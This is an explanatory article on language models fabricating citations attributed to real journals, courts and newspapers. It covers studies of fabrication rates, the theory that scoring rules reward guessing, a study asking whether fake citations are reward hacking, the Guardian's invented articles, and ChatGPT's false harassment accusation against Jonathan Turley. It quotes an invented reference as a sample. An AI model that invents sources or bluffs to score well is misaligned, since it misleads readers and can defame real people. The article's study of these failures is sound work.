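# AI fabrication of citations and sources attributed to real publishers

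## What a fabricated citation is

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. The press often calls it a "hallucinated" citation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce one when a user asks for sources or for a text with references in it. It usually looks ordinary, with an author, a title, a date and the name of a real newspaper, court, journal or archive that had nothing to do with it (the "named source"). Lawyers have submitted fabricated citations to courts, researchers have published them in journals, and people have asked librarians for books and records that never existed.

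A citation tells the reader who said something and where to check it. According to the Bluebook, the standard guide to legal citation in the United States, its central purpose is to let the reader find the source efficiently. The Claremont Colleges Library's notes on legal citation add that a citation also shows how much weight an authority carries, for instance by giving the court that decided a case. A lawyer can tell from the citation alone whether a ruling comes from a supreme court or a trial court. A citation therefore influences even readers who never look it up, and a fabricated one influences them just as much. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) describes how a fabricated reference that gets past peer review stands in the scientific literature as "an implicit declaration" that a finding exists and supports the argument, and how later authors who copy the reference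 pass the error on.

### Identifiers

Titles repeat and names are ambiguous, so publishers, courts and archives also assign identifiers, which are codes that each point to one work or record.

The main identifying code in science is the DOI, or digital object identifier. It consists of a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash. The prefix starts with 10, followed by a number for the registrant, usually the publisher. The registrant chooses any suffix it has not already used. Each DOI identifies only one thing. *Numbering*, a chapter of the International DOI Foundation's handbook, calls the code an "opaque string" because nobody should infer anything about a work from its characters. The only secure way to learn what a DOI identifies is to look at the record the registrant filed. A string can therefore have the correct format, including a real publisher's prefix, even if no such record exists.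 Medical papers often also have a number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

English law uses two systems for citing judgments. BAILII's *Citation Search Help*, from a free online database, uses the example of Barber v Somerset County Council, a House of Lords case. The older style of citation gives the judgment's place in a printed series, in this case page 1089 of the first volume of the Weekly Law Reports for 2004. The newer style is the neutral citation, which the court itself assigns and which stays the same whoever publishes the judgment. According to *Neutral Citation*, a guide from the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, it usually consists of the year, the court and a case number, so Barber is [2004] UKHL 13.

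Archives number their holdings from the broadest level to the narrowest. The National Archives' *Glossary for Discovery* explains that in the British reference WO 95/234, WO is the government department, 95 is the series and 234 is the individual piece. Readers need the code for footnotes and, as The National Archives' *Citing records* explains, to order the record.

News has no comparable system, so a reference to a newspaper article identifies it by the headline, the reporter's name, the date and perhaps a web address. Each newspaper creates its own addresses, often using the date and some words from the headline, and can change or delete them later. Anyone can therefore invent a plausible address, and a dead link does not prove that the article never existed.

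Identifiers, where they exist, make checking fast. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, note that bibliographic details are among the few language model outputs that can be compared with an authoritative record. But a working identifier doesn't prove that a citation is real. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health for *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They used plain prompts and did not have documents looked up and given to the model before it answered. Of the fabricated citations in those reviews, 33 came with a DOI. Twelve of the DOIs were dead, and the other 21 led to real journal articles on unrelated subjects. A checker who only confirmed that each link opened a journal page would have accepted nearly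 two thirds of the 33.

### Fabricated, corrupted and miscited

Early in 2026 Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fake research papers, that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. He did not recognise the reference. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature, that the cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, where the work never appeared, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. This is a corrupted citation, a reference that gives wrong details for a real work. A reader can still use it to find the work, with some effort. The dental journal corrected the reference in March.

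A miscitation is harder to detect than a fabricated citation because the work exists and the details may all be right, but the work does not support the claim. Suppose an author cites a 2025 review by the psychologist Jessica Schleider to show that one therapy session can replace a full course of treatment. Schleider studies "single-session interventions", treatments designed to take one sitting. The review is real and found generally positive effects. But according to *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, its results were better in studies with shorter follow-up, which suggests that single sessions may work best as a supplement to other treatment. The citation would therefore mislead readers, and someone would have to read the review to discover the error, because a database search would only confirm that the reference is accurate.

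A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. It can be hard to tell from a corrupted citation, which refers to a real work but gets details wrong, because a reference can have so many errors that it is unclear whether any real work lies behind it. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real if they could find a publication that closely matched both the title and the authors, even if the volume, pages or DOI were wrong. By that rule, 35 of GPT-4o's 176 references were fabricated, 64 were corrupted and 77 were correct.

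Before the team called a reference fabricated, they searched Google Scholar for it, tried the author list and the title separately, repeated these searches in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, and finally looked through the relevant issue of the journal. A reference that a less thorough search fails to find may be fabricated, badly formatted or missing from the index. Naser took 75 references that an automated search of three databases had classed as hallucinated and had a model with web access look for them again. Of these, 8 turned out to be real.

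Models with web search still produce corrupted citations. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers, with search switched on, and asked for the full reference. Only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Some had one wrong detail, such as a page number. In others the authors, title and venue were all wrong, so a reader who looked them up would find a different work or none.

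### An invented reference, part by part

Naddaf and Quill quote a citation that an AI system fabricated during a 2025 study. The citation lists Schleider as first author. The table compares each part of it with the record.

| Part | As printed | What the record shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | Schleider, Abel and Weisz | Real researchers who have published together |
| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | No such article |
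| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | Real |
| Volume and year | 18, 2022 | Real, and they match |
| Pages | 351–378 | Plausible length, but two other articles occupy these pages |
| DOI | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012 | Opens like the journal's real DOIs, leads to nothing |

The choice of authors is convincing. In *Do Immediate Gains Predict Long-Term Symptom Change?*, Schleider, Abel and Weisz (2019) reported on a trial of a single-session intervention for anxiety and depression in young people. Weisz also supervised Schleider's doctorate at Harvard. Someone who knows the field would find nothing odd in the three names, or in a title that shares words with their real papers.

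The page range, 351–378, shows that the citation is fabricated, but only to a reader who checks the table of contents. In the 2022 volume of Annual Reviews' *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, page 351 falls inside an article on recurrent depression (329–357) and page 378 inside one on suicide among African American adolescents (359–385), so no article could span that range. The length is realistic, though, since two real articles in that volume are also 28 pages long.

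The invented DOI is even closer to a real one, differing only in the last six digits from 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-092500, which belongs to the volume's article on the training of clinical psychologists. A reader who compared the two by eye would probably be wrongly reassured, because a DOI identifies a work only if it is registered.

The authors, journal, volume and most of the DOI come from real sources, but the article does not exist. Schleider's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists no such publication for 2022. It does list a 2025 review of single-session interventions in volume 21 of the same journal. This is the real review in the miscitation example above, which Schleider wrote with seven other people, not including Abel or Weisz. Someone looking for the invented article might find the real one and decide that the citing author only got the year wrong. That would be a mistake under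 the rule that Linardon's team uses. The title is different and only one of the three authors matches, so the reference is fabricated, not corrupted.

Joe Shockman, who runs the citation-checking company Grounded AI, calls references like this "Frankenstein" citations, after the monster made of parts. They are to be expected from a program that composes references from patterns in its training text instead of copying them from a catalogue.

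### Older errors, and the question of who made this one

Wrong references are much older than language models. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Naddaf and Quill that "we already had so many inaccuracies" before generative AI. The usual ones were corrupted citations, with misspelt authors' names or wrong years, journal titles or DOIs, and miscitations, which misreported what a cited work contained. In both cases, somebody had cited a real work carelessly. Hosseini regards references to works that never existed as "a whole different problem".

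People can invent such references too, not just language models. Someone who fakes a whole paper needs a reference list for it, and so does a paper mill, a business that sells places on the author lists of papers. Nobody knows how much of the problem comes from papers like these, and a paper mill may itself use a language model.

Much of the case against AI is therefore circumstantial, and part of it rests on timing. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found that references to non-existent papers rose most sharply in mid-2024, and noted that AI writing tools were spreading at the time. The timing is decent evidence about the trend, since it is hard to think of another cause that would have arrived just then, but it does not show where a particular reference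 came from.

Another part is the type of error. Grounded AI had two models write 20,000 synthetic papers, recorded the most common citation errors in them, and used the results to judge how likely it was that AI had caused an error in a published paper. *Nature*'s estimate that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid AI-generated references relies on this method. Nick Morley, a co-founder of the company, also says that the citation problems of 2025 look different from those his team saw before language models spread. The company sells a tool for finding such errors, so it has an interest in the answer. The comparison is sensible, but it also requires knowing how often people make the same errors, and people often get a year wrong or mangle a DOI. When *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious papers by hand, they could not reach a conclusion on 13. Some of these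 cited regional journals in languages other than English, and some had mismatched details that a person could easily have produced.

The best evidence that a model produced a false citation is an admission, and admissions tend to show that both the model and a person contributed to the error. Brett Duane, a co-author of the dental paper that cited Cabanac, told *Nature* that the authors had used ChatGPT to help find possible references, and that this one was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", which had got into the draft inadvertently. A model can also corrupt a correct reference list that an author gives it to format, by rewording titles, changing DOIs or adding entries without the author noticing, and the printed reference looks the same in either case.

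The Schleider reference leaves no such doubt, because it came from an experiment and the researchers had the model's output. A reader who finds a faulty reference in a published paper or court filing would need a saved chat, or an author willing to say where the reference came from, to be equally sure, and usually has neither.

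## Why language models invent sources, and how often

A language model writes a reference the same way it writes everything else, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. This process doesn't include looking up the reference in a catalogue. In a memory-only answer, given without searching the web or a database, any correct detail about a paper has to come from what training left in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.

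Language models learn the format of a reference far better than its facts. Every reference list in the training text shows the order of authors, year, title, journal and pages, but a particular paper's page range appears only in texts that cite the paper in full, and for most papers there are few of those. The invented Schleider reference fits this account, since its DOI was wrong only in the digits specific to one article.

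The same unevenness appears when models cite real papers. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of a set of biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it, with search off. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the rest, probably because most texts mention a paper by its first author and "et al."

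### Facts that appear only once

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model by fitting it to a huge collection of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly general conditions a base model will produce errors even if every sentence in the collection is true.

The proof compares writing with answering a yes-or-no question. Suppose a tester shows the model a series of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors, and takes the model to accept a statement whenever it gives that statement more than a certain probability. A model that often accepts errors or rejects truths in this test will also write errors, at roughly twice the rate:

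error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. V/E is tiny for something like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

A model can learn most spellings from patterns, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. For these facts, the error rate has a floor that depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training text. Even a model that memorises every birthday it has seen must guess the others, and the number seen only once helps estimate how many are missing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next birthday belongs to someone new at about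 a fifth. A calibrated model that has to name a date for such a person spreads its guesses over the calendar and is nearly always wrong. So a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem includes corrections that lower this floor by about two percentage points, to 18%, for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

A page range or the end of a DOI is as arbitrary as a birthday. An earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), opens with the example of references to non-existent articles. The theorem predicts errors about works that few texts mention, but gives little reason to expect them about famous papers, whose details appear in many other papers. Few texts seem to mention Kalai's own doctoral thesis. In May 2025, without web search, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three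 different titles for it, with three different years and universities. All three titles would suit a thesis on machine learning, but no model got the title or the year right.

The theorem doesn't show that every language model must invent things. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never make an error. The people who turn base models into assistants could presumably make them behave more like that program, so something else must explain why assistants still invent references.

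### Why guessing pays

Companies turn a base model into an assistant in a second stage, post-training, which uses example conversations and rewards for good answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent information after this stage because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing.

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions that call for a reference, and both can answer 60 correctly. For the other 40, model A gives no answer, while model B guesses, with a 10% chance of being right on each. If a right answer gets one point and anything else gets nothing, B scores higher than A, about 64 to 60, even though B produces about 36 false references and A produces none.

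The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers. The test would include an instruction to answer only if confidence is above a threshold t, and each wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). Model A still scores 60, but B now scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44. A model that is 75% sure neither gains nor loses on average by answering, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. If it is less sure, it does better by declining.

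Of ten well-known benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. This supports the claim that benchmarks give models an incentive to guess, but it doesn't show how much fabrication that incentive causes, because the team did not train models under the two scoring rules and compare them.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came somewhat closer to a test by comparing open-weight models (which anyone can download) before and after post-training. The models answered 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine from memory. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained versions, while three of the four base models fabricated less when asked. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't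 explain the rise.

The low rate for base models probably doesn't contradict the theorem that base models must err. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so they may respond to a question with text that contains no citation to get wrong. This also makes the jump to 56.7% harder to interpret, because part of it may come from models learning to bluff and part from models learning to do as the user asks.

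The study could not separate the two. If rewards had taught the models to bluff, fabrication should have risen most on the questions where bluffing offered the greatest advantage, and it didn't. But a simple automated grader that used only surface features of the citations, with no information about whether the works existed, scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A careless human grader might do the same. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. The fabrication rates may be too high because the models were smaller than the leading assistants and the automated judge sometimes failed to confirm real works.

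### Familiar names

An assistant that has learned to decline still has to detect when it should. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of this in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthened or suppressed them to see how the answers changed.

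The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. Features that lead it to say it lacks the information are active for practically any question. When a question names someone who appears often in the training text, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress these default features and the model answers. When the question names Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the default features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

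The researchers also traced a citation. They asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the right field that Karpathy did not write. For the less famous Josh Batson, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper. In the Karpathy case several of the features for known people were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined there too. So the familiar name had apparently switched off the default even though the model could not connect Karpathy with the right papers. (This is a corrupted citation, but the same failure could presumably produce an invented title.)

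This suggests that famous publishers carry a particular risk. The *Guardian* and *Nature* are very familiar names, so a request for a *Guardian* article on some minor event might switch off the default in the same way, even if the model has retained nothing about any such article. But the researchers tested people's names, not publishers, with a handful of prompts in one small model that is now old. Not every intervention worked as expected, either. Activating the features for unknown names, for instance, was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

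Invented references may also contain famous names simply because well-known journals and authors appear often in the training text. This makes their names likely tokens in any reference, whether or not a default is involved.

### Rates without search

How often language models fabricate citations depends heavily on the test. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots for references on neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening brain conditions. The table compares their results with those of three other studies. All the models had search turned off.

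| Study | Tested | Models | Task | Fabrication rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linardon and colleagues | June 2025 | GPT-4o | Six literature reviews on mental health | 19.9% |
| Naser | Published 2026 | Ten small and mid-sized models | Lists of papers in four fields | 11.4% to 56.8% by model, or 9.3% to 23.8% with looser matching |
| Seifi and Seyfi | March 2026 | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | Ten references on each of ten topics | 28.3% (27%, 8% and 50%) |
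| Topaz and colleagues | April and July 2026 | 26 models | One missing reference per biomedical passage | 55.4% (10.2% to 98.4% by model) |

Naser's two ranges come from the same answers. The higher range counts as "hallucinated" every reference that failed a fairly strict automated match. Naser labeled 58.3% of those references "probable real" because they were close to a real work, and only 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. The lower range, from 9.3% for GPT-5-mini to 23.8% for Kimi K2.5, is therefore the better estimate of fabricated citations, though it probably includes some that are corrupted rather than fabricated.

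Under the strict match, references also failed more often when the prompt asked for recent advances (74.1%) than when it asked for the most important papers in the field (55.0%). This was true of every model. The training account predicts this gap, since older and much-cited papers appear in more of the training text.

These two figures don't fit with the rates by model. The worst model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed on 56.8% of its references, and the rate for all references together was 41.7%. If the two kinds of prompt had produced all the references, the overall rate would have to lie between 55.0% and 74.1%. The paper's appendix describes other prompts that may explain the difference. They gave the model a list of candidate papers and asked it to pick five, which left little opportunity to invent anything. The rates by model seem to include these picks, while the rates by wording seem to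 cover only references from memory. The paper doesn't state this, but it is consistent with the figures. If the picks always passed, they would have to make up between 24% and 44% of all references, which is plausible because the list prompts asked for five papers and the memory prompts for at least eight. In that case, the strict rates by model understate how often these models fail from memory.

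Naser also found no citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that told the models not to cite anything. This shows that models follow such an instruction, but the control is too weak to support Naser's conclusion that requesting citations induces fabrication. Naboulsi's comparison of prompts is better evidence that asking for citations matters.

Linardon and colleagues varied how familiar the topic was. GPT-4o fabricated 4 of 68 references on major depression (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%), which is much less studied than depression. Narrowing the question had no consistent effect on the fabrication rate. The rate was 46% in a review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder and 17% in a general review of the disorder, but for body dysmorphic disorder the narrower review had the lower rate. These differences could easily be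 chance, since there was only one review of each kind.

The finding that a familiar topic reduces fabrication is compatible with the finding that a familiar name can trigger it. The main papers on a familiar topic usually appear many times in a model's training data, so the model can often cite a real one. Fabrication would be more likely when a familiar name is paired with an unfamiliar work, but none of these studies tested that directly.

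Models can invent sources even when told not to. Seifi and Seyfi put an explicit instruction against fabrication in every prompt, and 85 of the 300 references were still fabricated. The results also varied widely by topic. Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on dangerously raised pressure in the skull, but nine of ten on complications of a type of brain haemorrhage. The models may have had weaker information about the works they invented, since 54.1% of the fabricated references lacked a DOI or PubMed number, compared with 26.0% of the others. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception and supplied an identifier for all eight of its fabricated references.

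The instruction may fail partly because it conflicts with a quota. The same prompts required exactly ten references from 2020 or later. Naser's memory prompts required at least eight papers, and only ones the models were confident existed. A model that can recall only four has to break one of those requirements. Someone who asks for "a few sources" might get fewer invented ones.

A model can also lower its fabrication rate by declining requests, though only two of the 26 models Topaz and colleagues studied did so to any real extent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. Among the references it supplied, the rate was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and had a fabrication rate of 13.0%.

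These two models make a good real case for the scoring argument. Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses. Opus 4.8 cannot have done so in more than 37.7%, which is all that remains after its refusals and inventions. Right-or-wrong scoring would put Sonnet 4.5 far ahead. But so would a deduction of three points per invention, because Opus 4.8 declined so often and still invented a good deal when it answered. Declining helps only if it happens on the right questions. (The comparison is rough, because the models did not all see the same passages equally often, and the team did not check whether a real paper supported the passage.)

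Newer models do better on average, but not reliably. In that study, the five models from 2026 fabricated 35.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for all the models. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini was much better than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was somewhat worse than Haiku 3.5 under both ways of matching. Size seems to matter more consistently. In the Topaz study, the smallest model from every developer with several sizes produced the fewest verifiable references, and the model that fabricated 98.4% was the tiny Ministral 3B.

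Fabricated references tend to change from one run to the next, as one would expect if models compose them afresh each time. When Naser ran the same prompt three times, only 28.6% of the references that appeared once matched a real work, against 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. References picked from supplied lists may have inflated the second figure. Fifty of the passages used by Topaz and colleagues had contained a fabricated reference in print. The models almost never reproduced it, and when they fabricated a reference, it was generally a different one.

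### What search changes

Most assistants can now search the web. When they do, the software retrieves documents and gives them to the model before it answers, so the model can copy a source's title, authors and date instead of reconstructing them from memory. But the search may return the wrong document or none, and the model may misreport a document it did receive. It can also add a reference from memory to the ones retrieved.

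In an early test of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to GPT-4 and to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve legal documents before answering. The best-known result is that the commercial tools "hallucinated" 17% to 33% of the time. The study counted any response that contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point, so a wrong statement about a real case was enough. The rate of invented cases could have been far lower, and Naboulsi reads too much into the range by citing it as a sign that "fabrication persists in a setting built to prevent it". Westlaw's tool did worst of the commercial products, giving accurate answers only 42% of the time. These figures are for 2024 products and are now mainly of historical interest.

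Search doesn't stop models from relying on memory. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the three models ran a search for 97.4% of the references, but the share of correct details still fell from 92.7% for much-cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. If the models had copied a good record, fame and age should have made little difference. Some of the fall may come from search engines that had not yet indexed the newest papers. The drop was about 10 points for Gemini 3 Flash and nearly 39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 1.8% of the details were invented outright, but every prompt named a real paper, so the test is weak evidence of how often a model with search invents a whole work.

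Language models also invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in answers from ten systems with search, mostly built on models from 2025. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Such an address probably never existed, but *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) notes about a similar check that no archive covers the whole web. These percentages are not rates of fabricated citations, because an invented address can accompany a real article.

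Whether a dead link has an archived copy hints at where the address came from. A real search index contains some pages that have since gone offline, and those usually have archived copies. Claude's links fit this pattern. For GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that the models wrote the addresses themselves, though the numbers are small (GPT-4.1 had only about 18 dead links). More searching did not eliminate the problem. Google's "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate of probably invented links at 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. When the team gave three models a tool for testing their own links, dead links in the final answers fell below 1%.

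None of these tests measures how often a current assistant with search on invents a whole work. The nearest result from late 2026 concerns a related skill, noticing that a work doesn't exist. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that a group of scientists can run on its own computers. Its developers turned on live web search and gave it 100 requests about papers they had made up. The system correctly declined 98% and 100% of the time with two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and at least 72% of the time with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

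The developers were testing their own system, and spotting an invented paper is a different task from finding sources. Still, the contrast with answers given from memory alone is large. When Topaz's team asked OpenAI's two gpt-oss models for references without search, one model fabricated 78.6% of its references and the other 89.2%.

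## Newspaper articles that were never published

Early in 2023, a researcher asked the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, about an article it had supposedly published a few years earlier under the name of one of its reporters. The reporter couldn't remember writing it, but the request seemed reasonable because the reporter had covered the subject, according to InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"*. Staff searched for the article but found no trace of it, because ChatGPT had made up the reference.

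Chris Moran, the *Guardian*'s head of editorial innovation, described the case in the paper and wrote that the piece "seemed believable to the person who absolutely hadn't written it". That isn't very surprising, because reporters write hundreds of articles and forget most of them, and a model that has learned which names go with which subjects tends to give a reporter the sort of headline that reporter writes. MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group* mentions that, in the week of Moran's piece, a student asked the archive team about another missing article by a named journalist. The *Guardian*'s systems had no trace of that one either.

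ChatGPT had supplied only a reference, so the staff had no text to examine and had to rely on the paper's records. Headlines about "fake articles" are a little misleading here, because ChatGPT had not written an article or imitated the paper's design.

### How an archive shows that an article never existed

It is hard to prove that a newspaper never published an article, because a search of its archive can miss a real one. Editors rewrite headlines after publication, and the headline on the website often differs from the one in print. The article may have run only in print, in a sister paper, or under another reporter's name. The newspaper may also have deleted it because it was wrong or somebody threatened to sue.

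If a search for the headline finds nothing, the next step is to look in the newspaper's publishing system for everything by that reporter around that date, then for anything on the subject by anyone, and then to go through the printed pages. If all this fails, someone has to check what the paper has removed. Tobitt reports in *Generative AI and The Guardian*, a 2023 interview with Moran for the trade publication Press Gazette, that the *Guardian* searched its archives "and even lists of deleted stories" before concluding that the articles had never existed.

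Deletion records let a newspaper tell a deleted article from an invented one. Readers cannot tell them apart, because in both cases the link is dead and the website's search finds nothing. Legal removals need particular care, since the archive desk may not know about a settlement that made the paper take a story down, and the only note of it may be in the lawyers' files. Without deletion records, the paper can honestly say only that it found no match for the reference, and a suspicious reader can go on believing that it suppressed the story.

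Readers can't do this check themselves, and a missing copy in the Wayback Machine is only weak evidence that an article was never published. The newspaper's staff have to check a reference that ChatGPT wrote in seconds. A precise reference is much easier to disprove than a vague one. If it gives an exact date, staff can look through that day's paper, but if it gives only "a few years ago", they may have to go through everything the reporter wrote around that time.

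A staff reporter's article in a national newspaper normally leaves traces in the publishing system, the printed pages, commercial news databases and other people's links. Even a careful search could miss something, but it is very unlikely that all of these traces would vanish. When a search of a well-kept archive finds none, it is reasonable to conclude that nobody wrote the article.

### What the Guardian did next

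The *Guardian* set up a working group and a small engineering team to study generative AI, talk to academics and other organisations, train staff and experiment safely. In June 2023 it published three principles for using the technology. As Tobitt describes them, a journalist who wants to use generative AI must explain how readers would benefit, get an editor's approval and disclose its use to readers. It must also improve the quality of the work. When choosing tools, the paper considers whether their makers have dealt fairly with permission and payment.

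By the time of the interview, the paper had given demonstrations to 270 people in its British newsroom and to all of its American and Australian staff. Moran advised reporters to mostly avoid these tools for research, and said that failing to find something on Google was an especially bad reason to ask ChatGPT for it. This is good advice, since an article Google can't find is probably obscure, if it exists at all, and models are least reliable on obscure works.

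The Guardian later revised its editorial code for the first time since 2011, and the new version warns that material from generative AI is "not reliable or consistent", according to MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code*. The paper has since made AI training mandatory for all staff and begun to develop its own AI tools, including one for searching archives, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*. An AI assistant drafted that report before a human edited it. In March 2026, when the paper was rolling out its first AI product for readers, *Why The Guardian's First Reader-Facing AI Product Isn't A Chatbot* explained that the paper had not wanted a chatbot that might misrepresent its journalism.

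Nearly all of this governs how the *Guardian* uses AI, and none of it can stop another company's chatbot from inventing a *Guardian* article. The archive tool is the most relevant measure because it might make requests for missing articles quicker to answer. But it could only settle those requests if it covered deleted articles as well as published ones.

### Jonathan Turley and the Washington Post

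That same spring, ChatGPT cited a newspaper article that did not exist and could have ruined someone's career. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, wanted to see what the chatbot would produce about harassment in American law schools. He asked whether it was a problem and requested "at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles". *Defamed by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2023) reproduces the prompt and the part of the answer about Turley.

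The fourth example was Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University and a newspaper columnist. According to the answer, a former student at Georgetown University Law Center had accused him of sexual harassment during a class trip to Alaska. The answer included a quotation describing the student's complaint and credited it to the *Washington Post* of March 21, 2018, with no headline or reporter's name.

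Volokh emailed Turley, who saw at once that the story was false. He had never taught at Georgetown, he had not taken students on any trip in 35 years of teaching, and nobody had ever accused him of harassment. The *Post* article doesn't exist, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?*, which cites Turley's column and the *Post*'s own report on the case.

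A denial would prove little on its own, because a guilty person would also deny the accusation. The wrong university is better evidence, since anyone can look up where a professor works, but neither shows whether the *Post* ran such an article. The *Post* was best placed to settle that, because ChatGPT's answer gave a name and an exact date to look for in its archive.

The prompt probably contributed to the error by asking for at least five examples. IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Falsely Accused Me Of Sexually Harassing A Student'* reports that Turley later told Fox News the answer had named five professors and that three of the stories were clearly false. If the other two were real, the model may have run out of real cases it could produce.

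Turley raised the possibility of political bias, but conceded that his own case might not reflect it. A test from the same month suggests a simpler explanation. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *ChatGPT Has a Sexual Harassment Problem* (2023), a philosopher's blog post, describes putting similar questions to ChatGPT and repeatedly asking for more examples. ChatGPT kept inventing them. Several of the people it named were academics who had published on sexual ethics and had not been publicly accused of misconduct. The model had apparently connected people who write about a subject with people accused of misconduct. The test was informal and the answers changed with the wording, but political bias would not explain this pattern very well.

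When the *Post* investigated the false story, it found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation. Microsoft replied that it was taking steps to make its search results safe and accurate. Someone who checked ChatGPT's answer against Bing's might have taken the match as confirmation, but both systems used OpenAI models, and Bing could also have found the claim on the web.

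Asking the person named in a supposed article can be a better way to check whether it is real. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told an *Insider* journalist that the AI researcher Kate Crawford was a leading critic of the podcaster Lex Fridman, and gave supporting links and citations. The journalist contacted Crawford, who said they were all fabricated.

By late 2024 ChatGPT no longer answered questions about Turley. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that it produced an error and ended the chat whenever his name appeared in a prompt. The same happened with Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, and with the name David Mayer. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Turley (2024), *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complained that he had been first defamed and then deleted. OpenAI had not explained the block when 404 Media reported it,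 so any link between the block and the false accusation is a guess. If the block was meant as a remedy, it was crude, since it also kept users from getting true information about him.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

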